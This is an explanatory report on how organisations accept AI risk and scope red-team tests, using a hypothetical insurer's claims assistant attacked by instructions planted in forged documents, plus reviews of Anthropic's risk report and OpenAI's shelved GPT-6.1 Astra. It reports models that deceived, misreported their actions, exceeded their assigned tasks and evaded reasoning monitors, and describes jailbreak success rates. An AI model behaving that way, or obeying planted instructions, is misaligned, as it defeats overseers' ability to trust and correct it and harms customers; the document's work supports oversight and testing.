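The official also needs the power to do something other than accept the risk. A manager who can't pay for a repair or postpone a launch has no real choice. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces a related NIST control, describes authorising officials as senior people who oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. An earlier wording of the control, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, calls the process an inherently federal responsibility, which rules out handing it to a contractor. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which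 runs the main US public health insurance programmes, the chief information officer decides.

The procedure can ensure that a named official signs, but not that the official reads more than the executive summary. An official with two hundred systems to authorise may come to treat signing as the last step of a launch rather than as a decision to accept the remaining risk.

### High-impact AI in federal agencies

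US agencies have had to follow extra rules for some AI systems since April 2025, under memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A flood assistant that decided who got paid would probably qualify. The agency would have to test it for risks and benefits before use, assess its impact before and during use, train staff to oversee it, and offer claimants a remedy or an appeal. If the system didn't comply, the agency would have to stop or pause it. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

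An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says a waiver is allowed if meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver each year and can revoke it. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must track their waivers and report them to OMB, and *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that they must release them publicly. Small, short pilots may be exempt if the officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable.

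An official who accepts the 2-in-40 result knows roughly what can go wrong, whereas one who waives the test accepts a risk of unknown size. An official may justify a waiver by claiming that testing would make things worse, but that is a factual claim and needs evidence. Because waivers must be published, claimants and journalists can at least see that one exists. If the insurer skipped a test, nobody outside the insurer would learn of it.

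### "Judged to be acceptable"

EU law is looser. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't set a threshold or specify who judges, but the duty falls on the provider, so the insurer would be the first to judge the health-pricing tool's remaining risk.

The provider has to make that judgement for each hazard and again for the system as a whole, because the combined risk can be unacceptable even when each individual risk is acceptable. If the pricing tool has ten independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, and a director who would accept each risk separately might hesitate to accept that total.

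In the text published by the European Commission, Article 9(5) also sets the order in which providers must address risks. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. On a strict reading, the insurer can't accept the risk of planted text in medical letters merely because a workable filter is expensive. The insurer's lawyers would reply that Article 9 covers only risks the provider can "reasonably" reduce. NIST's official has more freedom than the insurer, and may accept a weakness because the value of the agency's work justifies it.

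Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised an earlier draft of the EU AI Act in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable if read narrowly, since one more precaution is nearly always possible. They preferred a reasonableness test that takes costs and benefits into account. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance, and the people affected to have a say, because deciding what is acceptable involves values. The final wording no longer requires every possible precaution, but it still doesn't mention cost.

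Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU AI Act treats AI as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable, although trust depends on much more. A patient has little reason to trust the pricing tool just because the insurer has found its own risks acceptable.

For the insurer, the lack of outside review seems a bigger problem than the lack of a number in Article 9(5). Defenders of the article can fairly argue that no single number could suit border control, hiring and health insurance. Makers of medical devices have also worked for years under ISO 14971, a standard that has each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a notified body reviews that work for many devices, whereas the insurer would assess its pricing tool alone.

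The EU's 2025 code of practice describes this step more fully for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it write down in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining levels of dangerous capability. They leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that work less well than expected. They go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer still chooses the levels and the margin, but has to commit to them before seeing the results, which makes them harder to change afterwards.

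### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

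Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

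The two opinions are compatible, just as a low best guess is compatible with the 14% upper bound after 20 clean attempts, and the person deciding needs both opinions.

METR's reason for its guess also affects how long the guess will hold. If a model is safe because it can't do much, that reassurance doesn't extend to a more capable model, whereas good safeguards might protect against the next model too. Anyone who accepted the risk on METR's grounds should therefore decide again for every new model.

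Anthropic made the decision to keep using and selling the models, and based it partly on things METR hadn't assessed, such as the value of the company's work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, lists a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI developer. No test of a model can measure those benefits, and someone who doesn't work at Anthropic may rate them lower.

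Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a safety policy that gives the board, a trust that helps oversee the company, and senior executives including the chief executive a chance to veto big advances in capability. The company can change the policy whenever it likes. The policy also distinguishes a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what competitors' models already pose. It is legitimate to consider what the alternatives already pose, but if every developer accepts only the small risk its own model adds, nobody has accepted the total.

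In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly split verdict with much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Even when a company has a written threshold, someone has to decide when a model has crossed it.

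Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a division of labour in which evaluators publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions about the risks" so that the public can hold the company to account for its decisions.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report didn't identify them, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

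NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the tests also found improvements. The model was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The test scores were evidence, and OpenAI decided that they outweighed the improvements and a launch that was days away.

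In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, drawing on the company's documentation, reports that it also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

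So one model with a reporting problem stayed inside the company and another went on sale. OpenAI may have been consistent, since failing to mention a missing file is less serious than misreporting one's own actions, and the later model didn't have the earlier one's record of exceeding its authority. But Jain's bar was not a published number, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it or OpenAI lowered it.

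### What a written finding does to the risk owner

Once the assessor's report arrives, the head of claims can no longer truthfully say that nobody knew about the solicitors' letters. From that date, the insurer knows about them, and anyone who later investigates a loss can ask what the insurer did next.

A US court case shows how hard it can be to keep such a document private. In July 2019 the bank Capital One disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 106 million people. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to report on the breach. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and the bank refused, citing a rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

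Mandiant had already been on call to do much the same work for the bank before the breach, and the judge wasn't persuaded that its report would have looked very different without a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. An ordinary test before a launch has an even weaker claim to protection from disclosure than this breach report did, because the company plainly wants the test for business reasons. Courts elsewhere have different rules on disclosure, so the insurer would need local advice.

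Some companies respond by sending every report through their lawyers or by asking for findings over the phone. This can protect them in court, but it also keeps the findings from the engineers who have to fix the filter. The assessor can help more by writing precisely. A finding such as "two of forty letters, from an ordinary account, on the March version" is more useful to both the insurer making repairs and a court weighing the evidence than "the system is insecure", which may not be true.

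The record can also help the risk owner. Suppose a forged letter works in July. If the file shows that the head of claims read the finding, compared the cost of a repair with the likely loss, and capped the payments, the insurer can argue that it took reasonable care. With only the finding on file, the insurer appears to have ignored it. When the US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020, it criticized the board, among other things, for failing to hold management to account over concerns raised by internal auditors.

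The head of claims can sign to accept the loss of the insurer's own money, but can't waive a customer's right to privacy. If the assessor reports that customer A can read customer B's file, accepting the finding doesn't make the next disclosure lawful, and the signed page would show that the insurer knew of the risk beforehand.

### Letting government refuse

The same difficulty is much larger for the most capable AI models, because many of the people at risk have no dealings with the company that accepts the risk. Several proposals would therefore let the US government block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three that were in Congress as of 4 December, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's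 release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that in June 2026 he argued for a power to block releases, when few others did. The company's leaked draft bill still drew criticism. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model, while overriding much of state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger in some respects and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills in Congress, and not clearly better than no new law.

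How high the bar should be matters so much because the evidence is usually incomplete. On the evidence in METR's October review, the outcome would depend on who had the legal burden of proof. If the government had to prove that the model was dangerous, the model would be allowed through, because the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low. If the company had to prove that the model was safe, it would be stopped, because a report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment would not meet that burden.

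The best argument for a power to block a release is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to competitors that don't have to wait. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, and it puts the decision with someone who answers to the people at risk as well as to shareholders.

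But blocking a safe model also does harm. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons already turn away legitimate biologists, and a regulator that takes the blame for disasters but not for delays will also tend to be too cautious. It would rely on the same immature tests as the companies, with fewer people who understand them. An official might also block a model, or let one through, for political reasons. These objections support requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals to a court. They are less persuasive against giving it the power to block models at all, since the companies face pressures of their own and nobody can appeal against their decisions.

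In the European Union, the Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after release. A power to block release beforehand would take only part of the decision away from the company. A regulator that allowed a release would not be accepting the risk on the company's behalf, just as a driving examiner does not accept the risk of a new driver's accidents. The developer would still have to decide whether to release the model and answer for the consequences.

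## How should the scope follow from the decision?

The person accountable for launching the claims assistant needs evidence about that launch, and may not get it if the company commissions a test before it knows what the test is for. In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* (2026), the AI Research Center warns that a red team can break a system in minutes, and the institution can then spend weeks discovering that the failure "proves almost nothing". This can happen if the testers attacked a different version or nobody had said what the result was for. The Center advises starting with the decision and naming the person who will make it.

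### Planning backwards

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has planned measurements this way for at least twenty years. EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) illustrates its seven steps with an incinerator whose ash may contain cadmium, a toxic metal. For each container of ash, the plant manager has to choose between an ordinary landfill and a far more expensive one for hazardous waste. The planning team describes the problem, states the choice, lists the information it needs and sets the boundaries of the study. It then writes a rule linking results to actions and decides how often it will tolerate each kind of wrong choice. It decides how many samples to take only in the seventh step, when the manager already knows what each result will lead to.

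The insurer can follow the order of EPA's steps, which EPA recommends even for studies that can't use random sampling. It can't apply EPA's statistical methods directly, because fraudsters adapt to the insurer's filter, whereas ash doesn't react to a sampling plan, and nobody can draw a random sample from next year's attacks.

NIST, a US standards agency, now proposes something similar for AI. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has each organisation build its assessment from its own objectives instead of running a standard list of tests. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a risk consultant, worries that companies will turn even this into a checklist. Marks would rather ask what an evaluation proved than whether the system passed.

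The insurer first writes down the decision, its date and its owner. It can use EPA's template, which is to determine whether some unknown fact requires or supports some action. The board might write, "Determine whether the assistant resists forged documents well enough to pay claims of up to 5,000 euros without an employee's approval." The board meets on 20 May, so a more thorough report that arrives on 3 June would be useless unless the directors are willing to wait.

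The second step is to write the claim that the evidence must support. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a "Validity Case" that ties evidence to one stated claim and one use. Their proposal is meant for systems that judge people, such as hiring software, but their medical example applies more widely. Evidence that a system reliably detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina supports only that claim. The claim that it can guide treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence.

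"The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. A usable claim includes the version, the attacker, the failure and a rate, such as "When an ordinary customer uploads forged documents, the May version issues a payment order in no more than 0.1% of attempts." Majumdar and colleagues suggest also asking what the system must never be allowed to do. The insurer might answer that no customer may ever see another customer's file. No number of test attempts can show that this will never happen, so the insurer learns before paying anyone that it also needs a programmer to check the code that controls access to files.

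The third step is to say which result would change the decision. If the board would launch even after a bad result, it has no reason to pay for the assessment. The plan should also cover an inconclusive result, such as when a test copy breaks down after 90 attempts. EPA's incinerator team lists "take no action" among its options for this case.

### Deriving the rest of the scope

Once the insurer has those three sentences, most of the remaining terms follow from them.

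| Term in the scope | What determines it |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Every component that could cause or stop the failure in the claim |
| Threat model | Who would gain from that failure, and what they can reach |
| Access | What testers need in order to find the failure in the time they have |
| Effort | What a real attacker would spend |
| Number of trials | What each kind of wrong decision would cost |
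| Scoring rule | The event that causes the loss |
| Exclusions | Failures that would not change this decision |
| Events that require a retest | Changes that would make the claim describe a different system |

CSET calls the threat model the key concept in designing a red-team exercise. The threat model still comes after the claim, because the insurer can't tell whose attacks matter until it knows which failure it is asking about. For the board's claim, the attacker is a fraudster with a customer account, since an employee who can already approve payments has no need to trick the assistant. The testing budget should match what that fraudster would spend. The 2024 question bank by Feffer and colleagues likewise includes a question about whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's.

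The scope should also name someone who can stop the test. The AI Research Center recommends deciding in advance whether testers may keep exploring a severe flaw after confirming it, or must preserve the evidence and wait. If the insurer's test copy turns out to send real money, the tester should already know whom to ask.

Testers then receive the scope as instructions, and the wording affects what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version against five open models, which produced 20,812 usable attempts. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions included definitions of harm, the success rate was lower, at 15.1% compared with 18.7% without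 them. The kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model, at 1.31.

The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other features of those texts may explain part of the difference. All the attackers were AI models, and human testers may respond differently. But the main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much stronger model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions that produced it. The insurer should therefore attach the instructions to the scope, and the assessor should print them in the report, leaving out any details that would help a fraudster.

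### Three decisions about one assistant

The insurer's security team, its board and the mortgage bank all want to know whether the claims assistant is safe enough, but each has a different decision to make and so needs a different test.

| | Security team | Board | Mortgage bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to repair before launch | Whether to allow automatic payments up to 5,000 euros | Whether to offer the policies to its borrowers |
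| Owner | Head of security | The directors | Head of the bank's insurance business |
| Claim | None in advance, since the team wants a list of flaws | Forged documents succeed in about 0.1% of attempts, not 1% | The version borrowers will use keeps their files private |
| Result that changes the decision | A flaw serious enough to move up the repair list | A payment order for a forged claim | One reproduced leak |
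| System boundary | Each part alone, then all parts together | The whole route from upload to payment order | The September configuration, with the email tool and builders' estimates |
| Attackers | Customers, strangers and employees | Fraudsters with ordinary accounts | Other customers, and builders who submit estimates |
| Access | Everything, including the right to switch the filter off | A customer's access, plus the payment log for scoring | A customer's and a builder's access, plus a list of versions and settings |
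| Effort | Twenty days, mostly of skilled people | A fixed number of independent trials, then two open-ended campaigns | Five days on whatever earlier tests missed |
| Scoring rule | Severity and cost of repair | A payment order in the log | Another person's data in a session or an email |
| Exclusions | Precise success rates | Privacy and bad advice | Forged invoices, because the insurer bears that loss |
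| Retest after | Each repair | A new model, instructions, filter or payment limit | Any change to what borrowers will use |

The security team needs breadth. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) can help it check for gaps. The framework has six categories of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. It matches them to tests of the guardrails, the code that assembles the model's input, and the surrounding application. An assessor concentrating on forged invoices might miss that the assistant gives out-of-scope advice, such as telling customers whether to sue their neighbours. Zhou developed the framework around a single assistant in clinical research software, so it is better as a reminder than as proof of full coverage.

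Full access lets the team see which layer failed. Suppose the assessor plants 100 instructions in documents, the filter misses 30, and the payment rules stop all but one of those. The team learns that it relies heavily on the payment rules, which are ordinary code. It might then repair the filter even though almost no money would have left the account, because someone may loosen the payment rules next year. A tester who has reproduced one flaw should move on to a different kind, since the team gains more from finding a tenth flaw than from knowing that the first works in 31% of attempts rather than 25%.

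The bank's scope depends on what its borrowers will get, and the comparison of versions, tools and dates from the earlier section shows where the insurer's existing letter falls short. The bank can leave payments out, because a forged invoice costs the insurer money and the bank almost nothing, whereas a leaked file would hurt the bank's borrowers and its reputation. Benchmarks may help it choose between several insurers at the start. In preliminary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST says they can inform purchasing and may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but can't meet every evaluation objective.

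### How the cost of a mistake sets the number of trials

The board has one claim to test, so it can work out in advance how much evidence it needs. It starts by naming two success rates for forged documents. The directors could live with 0.1% of attempts succeeding, but would regret launching at 1%. After reading the security team's results, they put the chance that the true rate is 1% at one in five. The prior odds of the 1% rate, meaning the odds before the test, are therefore 1 to 4.

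Next the board estimates the cost of each possible mistake, a needless delay or a mistaken launch. Employees now approve claims between 500 and 5,000 euros by hand, which costs 10,000 euros a month, so a needless one-month delay would cost that much. The fraud department expects that at a 1% rate a gang would find a working invoice and use it about 40 times before anyone noticed, taking 200,000 euros. At 0.1% the gang would probably give up before finding one. The loss ratio, the cost of a mistaken launch divided by the cost of a needless delay, is 20.

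Launching is the better choice when the probability of the worrying rate times 200,000 euros is no more than the probability of the acceptable rate times 10,000 euros. In other words, the odds of the worrying rate must be at most 1 to 20. They start at 1 to 4, so the test has to cut them to a fifth. Kaur gives the general formula:

threshold = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

For the board, this is 1 / (20 × 1/4) = 0.2. The earlier formula for the number of clean attempts then gives ln 0.2 / ln(0.99/0.999) = 177.8, so the board needs 178 independent attempts without a payment.

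If a mistaken launch would cause 100 times as much loss as a needless delay, the threshold falls to 0.04 and the number of clean attempts needed rises to 356. The loss ratio has risen fivefold but the number of attempts has only doubled, because each additional 178 clean attempts divides the odds by five.

The directors' starting belief can matter more than the money.

| Prior odds of the worrying rate | Clean trials at a loss ratio of 20 | Clean trials at a loss ratio of 100 |
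|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (10% probability) | 89 | 267 |
| 1 to 4 (20%) | 178 | 356 |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 332 | 509 |

A product manager who wants to launch can cut the test from 332 trials to 89 just by expressing confidence. The board should therefore set the odds before the test, record its reasons, and use the more pessimistic figure if directors disagree. The acceptable rate also affects the number of trials needed. With even odds and a loss ratio of 100, Kaur calculates that distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes 915 clean trials, compared with 509 for 1% from 0.1%.

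With 178 clean attempts, the upper bound is 1.7%, which is above the rate the board is worried about. This doesn't conflict with the threshold, because the upper bound is based only on the test, while the threshold is also based on the directors' prior belief that the assistant is probably fine. A director who doesn't share that belief should ask for 299 clean attempts, which would lower the upper bound to 1%.

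EPA has planners set limits on both kinds of error, and the board should consider both. An assistant with the worrying rate of 1% would pass the 178-attempt test 17% of the time. One with the acceptable rate of 0.1% would fail it 16% of the time, and the insurer would delay needlessly. With 356 attempts, the worrying assistant passes only 3% of the time, but the acceptable one fails 30% of the time. If the board can run more attempts, it could plan for 434 and allow one payment, which meets the same threshold of 0.2. The acceptable assistant then passes 93% of the time and the worrying one 7%. The board has to choose this rule beforehand, because raising the allowance after seeing a payment would only excuse that payment.

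All these numbers assume independent attempts, which are expensive to produce. If the assessor writes 25 versions of each basic attack, and outcomes within each family of versions are as alike as in the earlier example, the rough correction raises 178 attempts to about 606, in about 24 families. With five versions of each attack, it raises them to about 250, in 50 families. The insurer can pay for machine time to run more versions of each attack, or for people to invent more attacks.

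The calculation depends on its inputs and leaves some things out. The true rate may be neither 0.1% nor 1%. At 0.4%, the assistant would pass the 178-attempt test about half the time. The formula also assumes that a launch at the acceptable rate causes no losses. If the directors expect some fraud losses even then, they should subtract them from the 10,000 euros that a delay costs, which raises the loss ratio and the number of trials. Writing the inputs down lets a sceptical director change one and see whether the answer changes.

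### When the insurer can't run enough trials

Since the loss ratio partly determines the number of trials, the insurer can reduce the number it needs by limiting its possible loss. If it caps automatic payments at 2,500 euros instead of 5,000, the gang's 40 payments cost 100,000 euros. The loss ratio falls to 10, the threshold rises to 0.4, and 102 clean trials are enough. At a cap of 1,000 euros the threshold reaches 1, so the directors' prior belief already justifies the launch and they need no clean trials. These figures assume that the lower caps save about as much staff time as the 5,000-euro cap. If most of the savings come from larger claims, a delay costs less under a lower cap and the loss ratio falls by less.

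Monitoring works in the same way. Suppose a fraud team would let 200 forged claims through before noticing if it checked payments quarterly, and 40 if it checked weekly. The loss would be 1 million euros with quarterly checks and 200,000 with weekly ones, so weekly checks reduce the required number of clean trials from 356 to 178. This reduction is justified only if the checks work, which the insurer can test by adding a few forged claims of its own to the weekly sample and seeing whether the fraud team catches them.

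For leaked files, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. If the bank worried about a rate of 0.1% and could accept 0.01%, the same odds of 1 to 4 and a loss ratio of 100 would require 3,575 independent clean trials. Limiting permissions makes more sense. The insurer can change the server so that the assistant can open only the files of the customer who is logged in, and have a programmer confirm that no other route exists. The assessor then needs only hours to check that the restriction is switched on and covers the email tool.

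A skilled campaign is another possible substitute. In Kaur's made-up example, the discriminating campaign has rates of 90% and 10%. One clean result from it would meet the board's threshold of 0.2, and two would meet the stricter 0.04. The insurer would first have to measure its own testers' rates on copies with planted flaws. When no feasible test is large enough, Kaur recommends saying so in the report and naming the evidence the decision relies on instead.

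Mukundan and colleagues list what should follow if the evidence still falls short: a narrower permitted use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of decisions that already relied on it. The board could choose the first and allow automatic payments only to bank accounts that the customer registered at least a year ago. A forged invoice that redirects money to a new account would then not trigger an automatic payment, however the model classified it. The board would have a narrower claim to support, and most honest customers wouldn't notice the restriction.

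### Reading a report written for someone else

Suppose the security team's assessor made 400 attempts, 60 of which succeeded, mostly against single components with the filter off. A director who reads "15% of attacks succeeded" might refuse automatic payments, although perhaps none of the 60 led to a payment order. Another director might read "we observed no unauthorised payments" and vote to launch. If only 25 of the attempts ran all the way to the payment function, the upper confidence bound on the rate of unauthorised payments is 11%.

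The board's report would be just as unhelpful to the security team. It would list 178 attempts that produced no payments and give the team nothing to repair, because the assessor never asked the assistant for another customer's file.

The insurer derived the assistant's preset threshold from its own fraud losses and staff costs, without accounting for borrowers' privacy. Marks says the question for a buyer is whether a vendor's results provide evidence about the way the buyer intends to use the product. Meeting the insurer's threshold is not evidence that the assistant would protect the privacy of the bank's borrowers.

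Customer service might misread any of the three reports as a forecast of what ordinary customers will experience. In the red-teaming part of a NIST pilot, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, 51 red teamers deliberately tried to make applications give away protected information, according to the AI Research Center. A separate field test looked at more realistic use, and NIST stated that it had not designed the red teaming to mimic real-world use. The insurer should study honest customers if it wants to know how often they get wrong answers.

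The assessor can prevent much of this by printing the decision, the claim and the exclusions on the first page. Anyone who receives the report later can then ask the four questions Marks suggests: what the test was trying to find out, why the testers chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test.

### Wording for the report's limits

The assessor should also state plainly what the report doesn't do. The board's report might use this wording:

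> The assessor tested the May version of the claims assistant only to inform the board's decision of 20 May on automatic payments of up to 5,000 euros. In 178 attempts, no forged document triggered a payment order, but this does not show that none can. Annex B lists the kinds of attack that the assessor did not try. The assessor gives no opinion on whether the assistant or the insurer complies with any law, regulation or contract, but the insurer should show its legal advisers any facts in this report that may matter to that question. This report is not a certificate, a conformity assessment or an assurance opinion, and the insurer may not describe the assistant as certified or approved by the assessor. The assessor has not accepted any risk on behalf of the insurer or its customers. The board decides whether to allow automatic payments and is accountable for that decision, even where it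 follows a recommendation in this report. The results apply to the configuration in Annex A and may no longer hold if the insurer or the model's host changes the model, instructions, filter, tools, payment limit or sources of documents.

In the paragraph on legal compliance, the assessor tells the insurer to show its lawyers the facts, because a finding can create a duty to act. An engineer who reads only "no legal opinion" may assume that the lawyers don't need to see the finding. If the insurer has already accepted the risk from a finding, the assessor can record that, for example: "On 18 May the head of claims informed the assessor that the insurer will run the assistant with finding 7 until 31 October. The assessor took no part in that decision."

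These paragraphs don't excuse careless testing. The assessor is still responsible for the facts, such as whether the 178 attempts happened and whether the log showed no payment orders. The paragraphs also can't make up for a misleading summary, because few directors will find a correction on page nine if the first page calls the assistant "secure". Lawyers should check the text before anyone uses it, since the effect of such limits varies by country.

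### Can a client use a narrow scope to avoid bad news?

An insurer that suspects its assistant obeys instructions in solicitors' letters could leave letters out of the scope, test only invoices and show everyone the clean result. Some evidence suggests that narrowing a test can improve the result. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they asked specifically for instructions for making the poison ricin. Naming the poison probably triggered the model's refusals. Forged invoices are a different kind of target, but a client who picks the target can clearly affect the score.

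A vague scope gives the same client even more room to leave things out. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming with a vague purpose can verge on "security theater". An insurer that orders "a red team of the assistant" can truthfully announce that outsiders attacked it, even if they only tried to make it tell rude jokes. Nobody can accuse the insurer of leaving out solicitors' letters, because the scope didn't specify what the test should cover.

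The omission is harder to hide if the insurer works backwards from the decision. The board's claim is about forged documents, which include forged solicitors' letters. The insurer can exclude letters only by changing "forged documents" to "forged invoices" in the claim, and a director can then ask what happens to the letters. An exclusion is legitimate if the failure wouldn't change this decision, or if the insurer can point to another test that covers it. The 2024 question bank also includes a question about why the organisers gave one vulnerability priority over others. The scope should record those reasons alongside the name of the person who approved each exclusion. That person should be the risk owner, who will have to answer for the gap, rather than the manager who wants to launch.

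The assessor also needs some freedom. The AI Research Center argues that the rules should fix the decision, the target, the testers' authority and the standard of evidence, and leave testers free to explore within those limits. The insurer might reserve a fifth of the hours for whatever the testers find suspicious, and the contract should let them report any flaw they happen to find outside the scope. The reserved hours don't belong in the count of 178.

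A small organisation may be able to afford an honest assessment only if the scope is narrow. The AI Research Center advises such organisations to examine one system in one setting, focusing on one or two serious risks and a decision that can change. A charity with 8,000 euros could learn whether its benefits chatbot reveals one client's details to another. If it spread the money over six kinds of harm, it would probably get only a few hours on each.

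A client can still avoid bad news by not commissioning the test that might reveal it. If the insurer doesn't want to know about privacy, no scoping procedure will make it commission a privacy test. The pressure has to come from someone else, such as the bank refusing to sign or a regulator asking for the evidence. An assessor has less power than either, but if the insurer insists on leaving solicitors' letters out of a test about forged documents, the assessor can turn down the job, or accept it on condition that they can state on the first page of the report who asked for the exclusion and that they advised against it.
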